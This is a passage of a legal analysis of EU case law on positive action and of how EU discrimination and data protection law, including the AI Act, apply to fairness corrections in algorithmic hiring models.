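The European Court of Justice case *Lommers* (2002) concerned the Dutch agriculture ministry's policy of reserving its subsidised nursery places for the children of female staff. Male staff could get a place only in an emergency. Women held about a quarter of the ministry's 11,251 jobs and few of its senior posts. A male official, H. Lommers, asked for a place for his unborn child, and the ministry refused.

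The Court allowed the scheme, reasoning that the ministry was reserving nursery places, a working condition that helped women stay in their jobs, rather than the jobs themselves. It then applied *proportionality*, which requires an exception to equal treatment to be appropriate and necessary for its aim and to preserve equal treatment as far as possible. The scheme met this test partly because there were only 128 places in 1995, women themselves had to queue for them, and fathers could still look for a nursery elsewhere. But the ministry had to admit men who were raising children alone on the same terms as women, since the reason for preferring women hardly applied to them.

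The judges admitted that such a scheme might perpetuate the idea that childcare is women's work. This objection is serious, and a shortage of places doesn't really resolve it, because the ministry could have allocated places by need.

The ministry had adopted the scheme in an internal circular, as Dutch equality law allowed. The case shows that an employer's own policy can count as positive action if it has a basis in national law.

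*Briheche* (2004) concerned the age limit of 45 for certain French civil service exams. France exempted several groups, including widows who had not remarried and needed to work. Serge Briheche, a 48-year-old widower with a dependent child, was not exempt and could not sit the exam. The Court ruled that EU law did not allow France to reserve this exemption for widows, because doing so automatically and unconditionally favoured them over widowers in the same situation. As in *Abrahamsson*, it added that the treaty did not permit a disproportionate preference.

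The French rule only governed who could sit a recruitment exam, yet the Court rejected it, which shows that its leniency towards early stages of recruitment has limits. The interview rule it had accepted from Hesse still allowed men to be interviewed, whereas the French rule barred Briheche from the exam altogether.

### The working test

For a preference in hiring or promotion, the judgments add up to four conditions:

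1. The preference is not automatic and unconditional.
2. The candidates have equal or nearly equal merit.
3. Each candidate gets an objective assessment that takes account of personal circumstances and can override the preference.
4. The measure is proportionate to a real disadvantage, which the employer usually shows through under-representation.

The second condition applies less strictly to measures that only offer training, an interview or help with childcare, but they must still be proportionate and must not exclude others in the same position.

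Later judgments do not seem to have changed this test for hiring. They have mostly concerned family leave and pensions, and the Court has been strict in those cases too. The Spanish law in *Roca Álvarez* (2010) gave employed mothers time off to feed a baby, but gave it to employed fathers only if the mother was also an employee. The Court refused to treat this as positive action, partly because it could keep women in their traditional role. That reasoning fits poorly with *Lommers*, although Spain, unlike the Dutch ministry, was not rationing a scarce benefit.

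In 2019 the Court rejected a Spanish pension supplement for mothers, reasoning that extra money in retirement does not address the problems women face during their careers. In May 2025 it also rejected the revised version, which required fathers, but not mothers, to show that having children had harmed their careers. These rulings suggest that an employer should connect its preference to the obstacle it wants to remove.

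The Court seems never to have ruled on a hiring preference for an ethnic minority. The wording of Directive 2000/43 gives no obvious reason to test such a preference more strictly than one based on sex. If the Court applied the same test to both, EU law would differ from US constitutional law, under which racial preferences face a stricter test than preferences based on sex. But an employer that relied on the same test would be extending case law on sex to a ground on which the Court hasn't ruled.

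### Exception to equal treatment, or part of it?

In *Kalanke*, the Court treated positive action as an exception to the individual's right to equal treatment, and courts read exceptions narrowly. *Affirmative Action in the United States and Positive Action in the EU* (Kaspar, 2021) calls this the traditional view. The justification is that Kalanke lost a promotion because he was a man, whatever had happened to women as a group, and he had done nothing to cause their disadvantage.

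On the rival view, equal treatment that leaves women at a disadvantage is not yet equality, so a measure that removes the disadvantage implements the principle of equality. Supporters can cite the Court's observation in *Marschall* that equal qualifications do not mean equal chances, and the change in wording from "equal opportunity" in 1976 to "full equality in practice" in later provisions. Even in *Kalanke*, the Court quoted an EU recommendation that described individual rights as inadequate to eliminate existing inequalities.

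The current wording, that the principle of equal treatment "shall not prevent" positive action, doesn't settle the dispute. It could mean that such measures breach the principle but are excused, or that they don't breach it at all.

If positive action is an exception to the principle of equality, doubts about whether two candidates are equally qualified will tend to count against the employer. If it is part of that principle, a court could accept a wider range of near-equal scores and a less detailed review of individual circumstances, provided the measure was a reasonable response to a proven disadvantage.

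So far the case law is closer to the exception view. The Court still used the language of exceptions in *Lommers*, and the new treaty wording did not change the outcome in *Abrahamsson* or *Briheche*. But the rules in those two cases were crude enough to fail on either view. A better test would be a carefully limited hiring scheme that passed only on the second view, and the Court has not yet reviewed one.

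### The Women on Boards Directive

In 2022 the EU legislature turned the test into a duty for some companies through Directive 2022/2381, usually called the Women on Boards Directive, which covers large listed companies. Member states had to set these companies a target for 30 June 2026 that either at least 40% of non-executive directors or at least 33% of all directors be from the under-represented sex.

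A company that misses its target must change how it selects candidates for the board:

1. It sets clear, neutral criteria before the selection starts, and applies them at every stage, including shortlisting.
2. It compares the qualifications of each candidate.
3. If two candidates are equally qualified in suitability, competence and professional performance, it prefers the one from the under-represented sex.
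4. It may depart from that preference in exceptional cases, when an objective assessment of the other candidate's situation reveals "reasons of greater legal weight".

The third step repeats the terms of the rule in *Marschall*, and the fourth takes its key phrase from *Badeck*. The legislature evidently wanted a preference that the Court would uphold. Countries may use their own rules instead if these are equally effective. The directive expires at the end of 2038.

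Two provisions add to the case law. A rejected candidate can ask for the criteria, the comparison of candidates and any exceptional reasons behind the decision. If a candidate from the under-represented sex presents facts suggesting that she was equally qualified, the company must prove that it followed the rule.

The directive doesn't apply to ordinary hiring, so it gives the example employer no permission. It is still the best official template for writing a tie-break. It also covers shortlisting, which shows that an employer cannot leave the careful comparison until the final round if a model has already removed most of the candidates.

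### Applying the test to measures 3, 4 and 5

Suppose group A is men and group B is women, women are under-represented in the job, and national law allows the employer to take positive action.

Measure 5, which prefers group B in ties, comes closest to the rule in *Marschall*, but as it stands it uses software to apply the same rule as Bremen's. If a man and a woman both score 81 and the woman always gets the last interview, her priority is automatic. The employer needs to add a saving clause so that a disabled man, or one returning from long-term unemployment, could get the interview instead.

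An employer using predicted scores must also show that equal scores mean equal merit. In *Marschall* the authority relied on official performance assessments of two serving teachers. A score predicted from an applicant's file is weaker evidence. Weerts and colleagues ask whether a woman with a score of 0.90 and a man with 0.92 would count as equally qualified. They suggest that an employer might treat scores within a set distance of each other, such as 0.05, as equal, and then prefer candidates from the under-represented group.

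Because the Court accepts "substantially equivalent" merits, a European employer has more room than an American one to treat close scores as tied before applying a tie-break. The range of scores treated as tied should be based on the model's measured uncertainty. If the employer instead widened the range until enough women passed, it would be hard to defend as a measure of merit.

Measure 3 lowers the cutoff for women from 70 to 65. An employer might defend it as such a range, because any woman who passes scores less than five points below any man who fails. The argument works only if a five-point difference is almost useless for predicting who would do the job better. If the difference does help predict this, a woman with 65 passes ahead of a better-qualified man with 69, which is close to *Abrahamsson*. Even if it doesn't, the lower cutoff applies automatically to every woman, and the man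 with 69 has no chance to put his case.

The employer's better argument is that passing only moves a candidate to the next stage. The Court allowed Hesse to interview every qualified woman without interviewing every qualified man. If the employer could prove that 65 was the real minimum for the job and that it used 70 for men just to limit numbers, measure 3 would look more like Hesse's rule. But 70 was the pass mark for everyone until the employer saw the results. The Court also approved Hesse's rule for candidates with equal qualifications, so this argument may well fail.

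Measure 4 passes the top 35% of each group, so women get a third of the passes, the same as their share of the applicants. Hesse also based a quota on women's share of a pool, but it used graduates rather than applicants and applied the quota only between equally qualified people. Measure 4 applies whether or not the men and women near the cutoff have similar scores. It fixes the result in advance and leaves no room for reasons specific to a candidate, so the Court would very probably reject it.

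The employer could pursue the same goal by setting a target of one third and ranking everyone together. It would prefer women only among candidates with nearly equal scores, and only until it reached the target, subject to a saving clause. That would be much closer to *Badeck*, although the employer might miss its target if too few candidates had close scores.

All this assumes that the measures count as positive action. Weerts and colleagues argue that many fairness interventions are instead ways of avoiding discrimination, but this is hardest to argue for a preference that openly decides results by sex.

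### Can software assess an individual?

Weerts and colleagues expect the Court to strike down fully automatic preferences, because such preferences cannot satisfy the saving clause. They add that humans would have to effectively review the preferences the system assigns.

The best argument against this conclusion comes from *Badeck*. Hesse's weightier reasons were fixed categories written into law. With the necessary data, software can check whether someone is disabled or has been unemployed for a long time about as well as an official can. The Court did not require open-ended discretion, and it left the national court to decide whether Hesse's procedure took account of each candidate's situation.

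But *Marschall* requires an assessment of "all criteria specific to the individual candidates", and a model uses only the data its designers chose to record. Suppose a man took two years off work to recover from an accident, but his file shows only a gap. A model may already have lowered his score for the gap, and a list of exceptions that doesn't mention accidents won't help him. A person reading his application could see the problem if the form gave him space to explain the gap.

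In the safest arrangement, the model finds candidates with nearly equal scores, the software checks whether any of the employer's listed exceptions applies, and a person reviews each pair before the employer applies the preference. The reviewer needs the authority to choose the man and should record why. The reviewer must also avoid reasons that tend to disadvantage women, such as long unbroken service that has no bearing on the job.

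Reviewing tied candidates individually is manageable for an employer with 600 applicants, since only the pairs competing for the last few interviews need attention. It is much less realistic for a platform that ranks hundreds of thousands of people and constantly produces ties. If reviewers there approve the default in a few seconds, a court could fairly conclude that the preference is automatic in practice. A low rate of exceptions wouldn't prove this by itself, since the Court accepted a clause that France and the United Kingdom had criticised for rarely making a difference. The employer would need records showing that its reviewers had looked at the candidates' circumstances and could have decided the other way.

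## When a fairness intervention is positive action in EU law

The Court of Justice's strict test covers only positive action. An employer that merely stops its model from discriminating does not need a saving clause, candidates of nearly equal merit or a national law that permits positive action. Legal scholars disagree about which fairness interventions count as positive action.

### The claim that fairness interventions are positive action

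Müller (2023), in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'*, argues that an employer could break EU discrimination law by trying to make its model fairer. His argument has four steps:

1. An intervention can give different scores to two people from different groups whom the original model would have treated alike.
2. Many interventions pursue *group fairness*, which means making a statistic such as the pass rate equal across groups. They therefore resemble quotas.
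3. The Court's test for quotas requires equal merit and an individual assessment.
4. Simply equalising pass rates ignores qualifications, and a fully automatic correction assesses nobody's situation.

Drawing on the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Müller suggests that a person might have to make the final decision on whether to apply a correction. That would defeat much of the purpose of building fairness into software. Müller sees more room for models that only choose whom to interview, because in *Badeck* the Court was more lenient about interviews and training places.

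The comparison with quotas has a mathematical basis. Suppose a model gives every applicant a high or a low score, and only high scorers pass. Among both men and women, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do the job well.

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, who pass | 50 | 20 |
| Low scorers, who fail | 50 | 80 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 32 |
| Would do the job well, and pass | 40 (80%) | 16 (50%) |

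A given score means the same thing for both sexes, but a woman who would do the job well is much more likely to fail than a man who would. To raise these women's pass rate to 80%, the employer would have to pass 48 of the 80 low-scoring women while failing every low-scoring man.

Even critics of Müller's position accept that if the groups really differ in the share of qualified people, equalising their pass rates or error rates requires treating similar applicants differently. But the example assumes that the records of who does the job well are accurate.

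### What an employer can justify

EU law lets an employer justify direct discrimination at work only on a few grounds written into the directives. The main one is a genuine occupational requirement, such as a theatre's need for a woman to play a female role. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, describes this as a strict test, which customers' preferences do not meet. The exceptions for age are wider. Positive action is a separate route with its own conditions.

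Indirect discrimination is much easier to justify. The employer must show that its practice pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. "Necessary" means that no less discriminatory option would work as well, and that the practice strikes an acceptable balance between the interests of the employer and the workers.

Hacker expects many models to pass this test. Predicting who will do well is usually a legitimate aim, and he thinks an accurate model will probably do it better than a person. Kelly-Lyth doubts that accuracy should be enough. She imagines a model that favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. Those applicants go on to be promoted quickly, but the managers promoting them may be biased. The model would then accurately predict only the managers' bias, and a court could require the employer to explain why those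 traits matter for the job.

She also concludes that an employer should use an equally accurate but less biased system if one is reasonably available. Arguably, the employer must also make reasonable efforts to debias its own system. The law on indirect discrimination therefore gives employers a reason to make some of the interventions that Müller considers risky.

A woman who challenges an uncorrected model will usually allege indirect discrimination, which the employer may be able to justify. But if the employer corrects the model with a rule that mentions sex, a man who loses a place because of that rule can allege direct discrimination, which the employer usually cannot justify. If courts treated every intervention as a preference, employers would often be safest leaving a biased model alone.

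### The reply in The Neutrality Fallacy

Weerts and colleagues reject the broad claim in *The Neutrality Fallacy*. Their argument also has four steps:

1. An intervention looks like a preference only if the results without it were neutral.
2. Those results are often not neutral, because the data, the model or the decision rule puts a group at a disadvantage.
3. Where that disadvantage amounts to discrimination, the employer already has a duty to avoid it.
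4. An employer that corrects it is complying with this duty, so the strict test for positive action should not apply.

The second step is the important one, and its strength depends on where the disadvantage comes from.

A recruiter may be slower to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman and so give her a lower assessment. If the recruiter's decisions were discriminatory, a model that reproduces them is discriminatory too. Ignoring sex when training the model on these assessments would preserve the men's unfair advantage.

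Training can also leave a model less accurate for a small group, because it minimises total error and most of that error comes from the majority. Giving the small group's records more weight can help. If the model becomes more accurate for that group and no less accurate for everyone else, the employer has not really preferred anyone.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. The developers of Breeze, a dating app, asked whether adjusting their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as other users would be preferential treatment. The Institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures. This supports the argument well, because Breeze wanted to equalise a group statistic. But a dating app does not have to compare job qualifications, and the ruling does not bind the Court of Justice.

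Lastly, somebody has to decide how to use the predictions, because the predictions alone don't determine who should get more support. Austria's public employment service used a model to estimate jobseekers' prospects, and gave less support both to those with the best prospects and to those with the worst. Sweden used similar predictions to give extra support to people with the worst prospects.

The argument about data is the most convincing, because the correction removes a legal wrong. The argument about decision rules is weaker. Every cutoff is a choice, but choosing one is not discriminatory just because another was possible. Weerts and colleagues accept that a rule openly preferring one group could still be positive action.

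### Telling a correction from a preference

Their criteria reduce to three questions. Is there evidence of a specific fault, such as biased ratings or lower accuracy for one group? Does the intervention address that fault without discriminatory side effects? Does it make anyone worse off because of a protected attribute?

| Intervention | Probable classification under these criteria |
|---|---|
| Predict a less biased outcome | Avoiding discrimination |
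| Give a poorly represented group more weight in training | Avoiding discrimination, if predictions improve for that group and get no worse for others |
| Use a feature only for the group in which it predicts performance | Avoiding discrimination, if it harms nobody |
| Force equal pass rates during training | Depends on the cause of the gap |
| Add points for belonging to a group | Preference |
| Set a lower cutoff for one group | Preference |

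Adding training data for one group can have subtle side effects. If a disease is more common in women and a developer adds extra women's records, the model may overestimate everyone's risk. In hiring, extra records from a group with unusually high or low ratings could similarly distort everyone's scores.

Adding points remains a problem even if it makes scores more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against using sex as a stand-in for life expectancy or driving behaviour when setting insurance premiums. An employer that adds points to every woman's score because women, on average, perform better than their scores predict makes a similar generalisation.

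### When nobody knows the cause

These criteria work well when an employer knows why its model produces a gap, but employers often do not know this and cannot determine it from the training data.

Suppose 40% of the men and 30% of the women at a company have good ratings. One explanation is that 40% of the women also do good work, but managers underrated a quarter of them. Another is that the ratings are accurate, and the women did less well because they received less training. The records and the model trained on them could be identical in both cases.

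Equalising the pass rates offsets a bias if managers underrated the women, but gives women a preference if the ratings are accurate. If the true figure is 35%, the employer overcorrects a real bias. Even when the overall size of the correction is right, it may help the wrong people, because equalising the rates does not identify which women the managers underrated. Weerts and colleagues raise this problem and doubt that equal-pass-rate methods effectively remedy biased records.

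The employer therefore needs evidence from outside the ratings. It could compare them with sales or error rates, or have someone mark a sample of work without knowing who did it. Published research on similar workplaces may also help. If the ratings are biased, the best remedy is to predict a different outcome, so that the employer doesn't have to guess how much to add for each woman. If the employer finds no evidence either way, a court could reasonably treat a correction that takes places from identifiable men as a preference, since the employer is claiming that the original result was wrong.

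Weerts and colleagues go further and call the boundary between avoiding discrimination and positive action artificial, because it treats today's unequal society as the neutral starting point. They propose a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, under which an employer would have to justify its choice of outcome, model and decision rule. The proposal is coherent as a reform, but it doesn't help an employer today. National courts still have to draw the boundary, because the directives require measures to avoid discrimination but only permit positive action.

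### Proxies and direct discrimination

The case for correction becomes much stronger if the original model discriminates directly. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some common forms of algorithmic bias may amount to direct discrimination. If so, an employer could not defend the model by pointing to its accuracy. The employer would have to correct the model or stop using it, and a correction the law requires is hard to describe as optional positive action.

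Kelly-Lyth describes two ways this could happen. First, the model may use a feature that is inherently linked to a protected ground, as pregnancy is to sex. She argues that marking an applicant down for attending a girls' school would be direct discrimination for this reason. Second, the model may have learned the prejudices of past decision-makers. For example, biased recruiters may have mostly chosen men, and the model may have learned to score men's traits higher. She and her co-authors regard this as an automated version of unconscious bias.

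The second argument could turn many ordinary cases of indirect discrimination into direct discrimination, so its limits matter. Slow speakers might sell more because slow speech helps them sell, or because clients prefer men. A model trained on sales figures would favour slow speakers in both cases.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, offer a test for inherently linked features that requires both *proxy capacity* and *proxy use*. A feature, or a combination of features, has proxy capacity if it can stand in for the protected characteristic. Proxy use occurs if the model relies on it to someone's disadvantage. For example, a photograph may reveal skin colour, but a model that analyses photographs need not use that information. The test is meant to find warning signs, and a model that passes it could still be unlawful. Kelly-Lyth notes that the Court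 has not decided whether a feature must overlap almost completely with a protected ground, or whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough.

A Court of Justice of the EU judgment of 18 December 2025 gives some guidance, though it did not concern an algorithm. Denmark required certain deprived housing areas to reduce their share of public family housing if more than half of the residents were immigrants from "non-Western countries" or their descendants. According to the Court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a person's nationality or country of birth is not enough by itself to establish ethnic origin, but a criterion that covers several ethnic origins can still be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin. The Court left it to the Danish court to decide whether Denmark's criterion was linked in this way.

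The Court also said that documents from the drafting of a law may help to show direct discrimination, which suggests that a model developer's design notes could do the same. It accepted that a greater risk of losing one's home can be less favourable treatment, so an applicant might argue by analogy that a lower chance of passing is enough.

These arguments can also help men who challenge a correction. A penalty on disparity can make a model reward traits that reveal sex, such as hair length in the experiment by Lipton and colleagues. If rewarding men's traits because of their link to sex is direct discrimination, rewarding women's traits for the same reason probably is too.

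### Metrics that preserve or change inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness metrics by how they treat existing inequality. A *bias-preserving* metric is one that a perfect copy of past decisions would satisfy. If managers approved 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a model that reproduces every decision makes no errors for either sex, so its error rates are equal even though it approves women half as often. A *bias-transforming* metric does not take the past decisions as correct. For example, the copied decisions would fail a metric that requires equal approval rates.

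They argue that EU discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which takes account of people's unequal starting points. A developer that relies on a bias-preserving metric may therefore have to justify the resulting disadvantage. They recommend bias-transforming metrics instead. Their example is the algorithm England used in 2020 to replace cancelled school exams. It based grades partly on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a weak school could receive a lower grade than she deserved. Officials switched to teachers' predictions, but that did not address the inequality that had held some schools back.

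Satisfying a bias-transforming metric may, however, require a preference. When groups differ in actual qualifications, an employer can equalise their pass rates only by treating similar people differently, as in the example with 48 low-scoring women. The Court's general support for substantive equality does not resolve this objection, because in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* it refused to turn that aim into a broad duty.

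Wachter and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing positive action, which in their view adjusts outcomes, from substantive equality of opportunity, which changes the criteria, for instance by relying less on recommendation letters. The distinction concerns an employer's method, not its choice of metric. Measures 1 and 4 both bring the pass rates closer together, but measure 1 removes a bad criterion, while measure 4 sets the result directly.

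### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) examines how the Act's rules for such systems fit with discrimination law. Article 9 requires a process for identifying risks to fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination. Article 10 requires an examination of training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 is meant to stop biased outputs from feeding into later decisions.

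These duties mostly concern a system's inputs, and Meding concludes that discrimination law still governs most of its outputs. The Act does not define "bias" or specify a fairness metric. Its duties fall mainly on developers, who may not know how an employer will use their systems.

The Act supports the view that correcting bias is ordinary compliance, since it would be odd for EU law to require efforts to reduce bias and then presume that they are preferences. But neither the duty to examine and correct data nor Article 10(5), which covers the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, authorises separate cutoffs.

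### No European version of the Ricci standard

EU law has no equivalent of the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires. The directives set no level of proof an employer must meet before changing a practice to avoid indirect discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU law also avoids fixed statistical thresholds, because courts judge each disparity in context. An employer can replace a model that disadvantages women without first proving that it would probably lose a lawsuit.

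In the US, such evidence can excuse disparate treatment, but the EU's list of justifications for direct discrimination includes no similar excuse. If a correction treats men less favourably because of sex, even excellent evidence that women would have won an indirect discrimination claim does not make the correction lawful. The evidence helps the employer only if it shows that the men were not treated less favourably than women in a comparable situation, or if it supports a valid positive action measure.

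The European rules also lack *Ricci*'s distinction between designing a test and discarding its results. A man who passed can still argue that the employer withdrew his pass because too many men had succeeded, but his complaint would have to meet the ordinary definition of direct discrimination.

Wachter and colleagues worry that a purely contextual approach lets developers pick whichever metric suits them. They suggest that courts start from *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, among people who are similar in some relevant way. In the hiring example, group B makes up 38% of those who fail the original model and 24% of those who pass. The employer could repeat the comparison among applicants with the same qualification. A common measure would standardise the evidence, but a court would still decide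 how large a difference was acceptable.

### Measures 1 to 4

Suppose again that group A is men, group B is women, and the employer has not yet scored anyone.

**Measure 1, dropping a useless feature.** This is the clearest example of avoiding discrimination, and it does not need a saving clause for positive action. The employer would have great difficulty justifying the old model, since an equally accurate and less discriminatory one was available. Supporters of the positive action claim can still point out that the employer searched for the feature because of its effect on women, and that four fewer men pass.

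**Measure 2 penalises disparity during training.** Müller's argument is stronger here because the penalty is designed to change a group statistic, and eight fewer men pass. Weerts and colleagues could answer that the penalty offsets biased ratings, but only if there is evidence of such bias. They also say that a general penalty is a poor remedy because it does not target the people whom managers underrated. The employer's position is reasonable if it has independent evidence of the bias, sets the penalty no higher than that evidence supports, and uses only job-related features. Without such evidence, a court might see a hidden quota, and the measure could not easily qualify as positive action because it has no saving clause.

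**Measure 3**, a cutoff of 65 for women, is a preference on its face because it sets separate cutoffs for women and men. The employer's best argument is that the model underestimates women, so a woman who scores 65 is as good a candidate as a man who scores 70. But proving this would show that the model is faulty, and the natural remedy is a better model. Applying an average correction to every woman instead is risky under *Test-Achats*. The employer would probably have to defend this measure as positive action.

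**Measure 4**, passing the top 35% of each group, could count as a correction only if the men and women who applied were equally qualified overall and bias explained the entire gap. An employer will rarely be able to prove that. The measure is very close to the pure statistical parity that Müller describes, and it would probably still count as positive action under the criteria in *The Neutrality Fallacy*.

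## EU rules on processing sensitive data to correct bias

An employer cannot measure a gap between groups, or train a model to reduce it, without knowing who belongs to which group. In the EU, the employer has to comply with both data protection law, which determines whether it may use that information at all, and discrimination law, which determines whether it may then treat anyone differently because of that information.

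### Which attributes are sensitive

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 9 bans the use of *special categories of personal data*, often called sensitive data, unless an exception applies. These include data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. The EU directives on discrimination protect six characteristics, four of which are also special categories: ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability (as health data) and sexual orientation. The other two, sex and age, are not special categories.

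The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls this "preventive protection", since an organisation that never learns someone's religion cannot hold it against her. This works fairly well when a manager reads applications, but much less well when a model does, because the model can find proxies for religion.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on a real Dutch audit. An agency looks for fraud among students who receive grants, using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. To find out whether these factors are proxies for ethnicity, the agency has to compare them with data on the students' ethnicity, which Article 9 bans it from collecting.

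### Why the usual exceptions don't fit

Explicit consent is the obvious exception, but it must be freely given. Job applicants may feel that refusing would hurt their chances, so their consent is usually invalid. Most other exceptions that might help require an EU or national law authorising the processing, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that did so for correcting bias in AI.

*Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, by Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, summarises their 2023 paper's arguments for and against a new GDPR exception for this purpose. An exception would let organisations test their systems for discrimination, and people might trust tested systems more. But storing sensitive data intrudes on privacy even if nobody misuses it. The data can also leak, and a company might collect it for other purposes while claiming to audit its AI. Even with the data, an organisation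 may not know how to remove the bias, because the techniques were still immature.

The two authors changed their minds repeatedly while writing and concluded that the choice was political. Their last objection seems the weakest, because an employer that cannot repair a model can still stop using it after measuring the gap. The worry about false pretexts is more serious and explains most of the conditions that the EU legislature later imposed.

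### The conditions in Article 10(5)

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act created an exception for *providers* of high-risk systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system. An employer that builds its own hiring model and uses it is both. Recruitment systems count as high-risk, but dating apps do not, so the exception did not cover Breeze, a dating app that the Dutch equality body had told to correct its algorithm.

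The processing must be *strictly necessary* for detecting and correcting bias. Van Bekkum interprets this phrase in light of the Court of Justice's privacy cases, which require the least intrusive method that works and a precise definition of the purpose. The employer should specify which bias it is looking for, which technique it will use and why that technique needs the data, because "making our model fairer" would probably be too vague. It should also use only a sample of the data if that is enough.

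The exception applies only if other data cannot be used to detect and correct the bias effectively. The Act mentions anonymised data and *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate real ones. Public statistics are often a poor substitute, because the ethnic make-up of a postcode describes all its residents, not just those who applied for the job. Synthetic data may work better, but a developer needs some real records to make it realistic, so an employer may need the exception to produce it.

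The security conditions require the provider to use technical means to limit reuse of the data, apply up-to-date protection such as *pseudonymisation* (replacing names with codes), control and document who has access, and ensure those people keep the data confidential. The provider must not give other parties access to the data. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, concludes that a European developer could not send the data to specialist researchers overseas, even if those researchers were better at removing bias.

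The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This rule suits a model that is trained once. But Ruohonen points out that developers retrain many models continuously, and each new version may need checking again. A developer that keeps the data in case it is useful later would have trouble justifying that as strictly necessary.

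Lastly, the provider must record why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Meeting all these conditions only lifts the ban in Article 9. The GDPR also requires a legal ground under Article 6 for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum thinks the most plausible one is a legal obligation, since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. A provider could also claim a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, but people could then object to the use of their data. If many did, the remaining data might no longer be representative.

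### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to a document from the Council of the European Union, the package would let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded jointly. They supported simplification as long as it did not weaken fundamental rights, Mondaq reports. They wanted processing of sensitive data to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial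 intelligence* records that members voted 569 to 45 for a version that added safeguards on strict necessity.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) six days before that provision was due to apply and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a.

| | Article 10(5), as written in 2024 | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may process sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model |
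| Necessity | Strict | Strict |
| Safeguards | Substitutes, security, access, no sharing, deletion, records | The same |
| Duty to look for bias | Yes, under the rest of Article 10 | Only for providers of high-risk systems |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2025 |

Article 4a requires strict necessity and the full set of safeguards, as the authorities had asked. Their request for a clearly limited scope had less effect, because the article covers any bias in any AI system that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Breeze can now use this exception.

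As the last row of the table shows, Article 4a applies from a date more than a year before its adoption. The regulation's stated reason is that providers should be able to correct bias while they prepare for their new duties. Those duties now start later, on 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems. Until then, a provider cannot easily rely on them as the legal obligation van Bekkum had in mind. Deployers have a similar problem, because the regulation expressly creates no duty for them to look for bias. Both may need to rely on a legitimate interest or argue that discrimination law supplies the obligation.

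The change matters most for employers that buy their software. Under the old text, only the vendor could have used the exception, although the employer knew who was applying. Now the employer can itself measure the gap in pass rates between groups. The ban on sharing the data with other parties still applies, so the employer may tell the vendor that 40% of one group and 25% of another passed, but not which applicants belonged to which group. The vendor would need that information to retrain the model with a penalty on disparity. It is unclear whether a vendor that handles the data only on the employer's instructions counts as another party.

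A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. It was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### If the groups differ by ethnicity

Suppose group B is an ethnic minority and the employer built the hiring model itself. The employer may now collect ethnicity data to measure the gap, but only as much as it needs. By a standard calculation, a random sample of about 320 of the 600 applicants would give it an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap half that size would take more than four times as many people, which exceeds the number of applicants. Strict necessity therefore favours a smaller sample than reliable statistics often need. Applicants can also decline to answer, and those who answer may not be typical.

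For measure 1, dropping a useless feature, the employer needs ethnicity data only to compare the two models' results. It can do this on a test set and then delete the ethnicity labels.

Measure 2, the penalty on disparity, needs a label for every training record it uses, so the employer must explain why a method that needs less data would not work. If the employer can do this, Article 4a fits reasonably well, because the employer can delete the labels after training.

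Measure 3 lowers group B's cutoff to 65, so the employer has to know each applicant's ethnicity when it decides. That use of ethnicity data is hard to call strictly necessary, because measure 2 produces a better ratio (0.89 against 0.875) without it. Separate cutoffs would also need new labels in every hiring round, which is hard to reconcile with an exception that ends once the bias is corrected. The employer could not simply reuse the labels it collected for measure 2, because Article 4a restricts reuse and the GDPR bars using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.

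Even if a data protection authority accepted all of this, measure 3 would still be direct discrimination unless it qualified as positive action. Article 4a does not change that test. Ruohonen notes that the AI Act leaves discrimination law unaffected. A lawful basis for the labels in measure 2 likewise resolves only the privacy objection.

Measure 5, the preference in ties, can run into the opposite problem. A carefully written tie-break for an ethnic minority might satisfy discrimination law, but Article 4a permits processing to correct bias, not to carry out a preference. To look up the tied applicants' ethnicity, the employer would need another exception, most likely one in national law.

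### If the groups differ by sex

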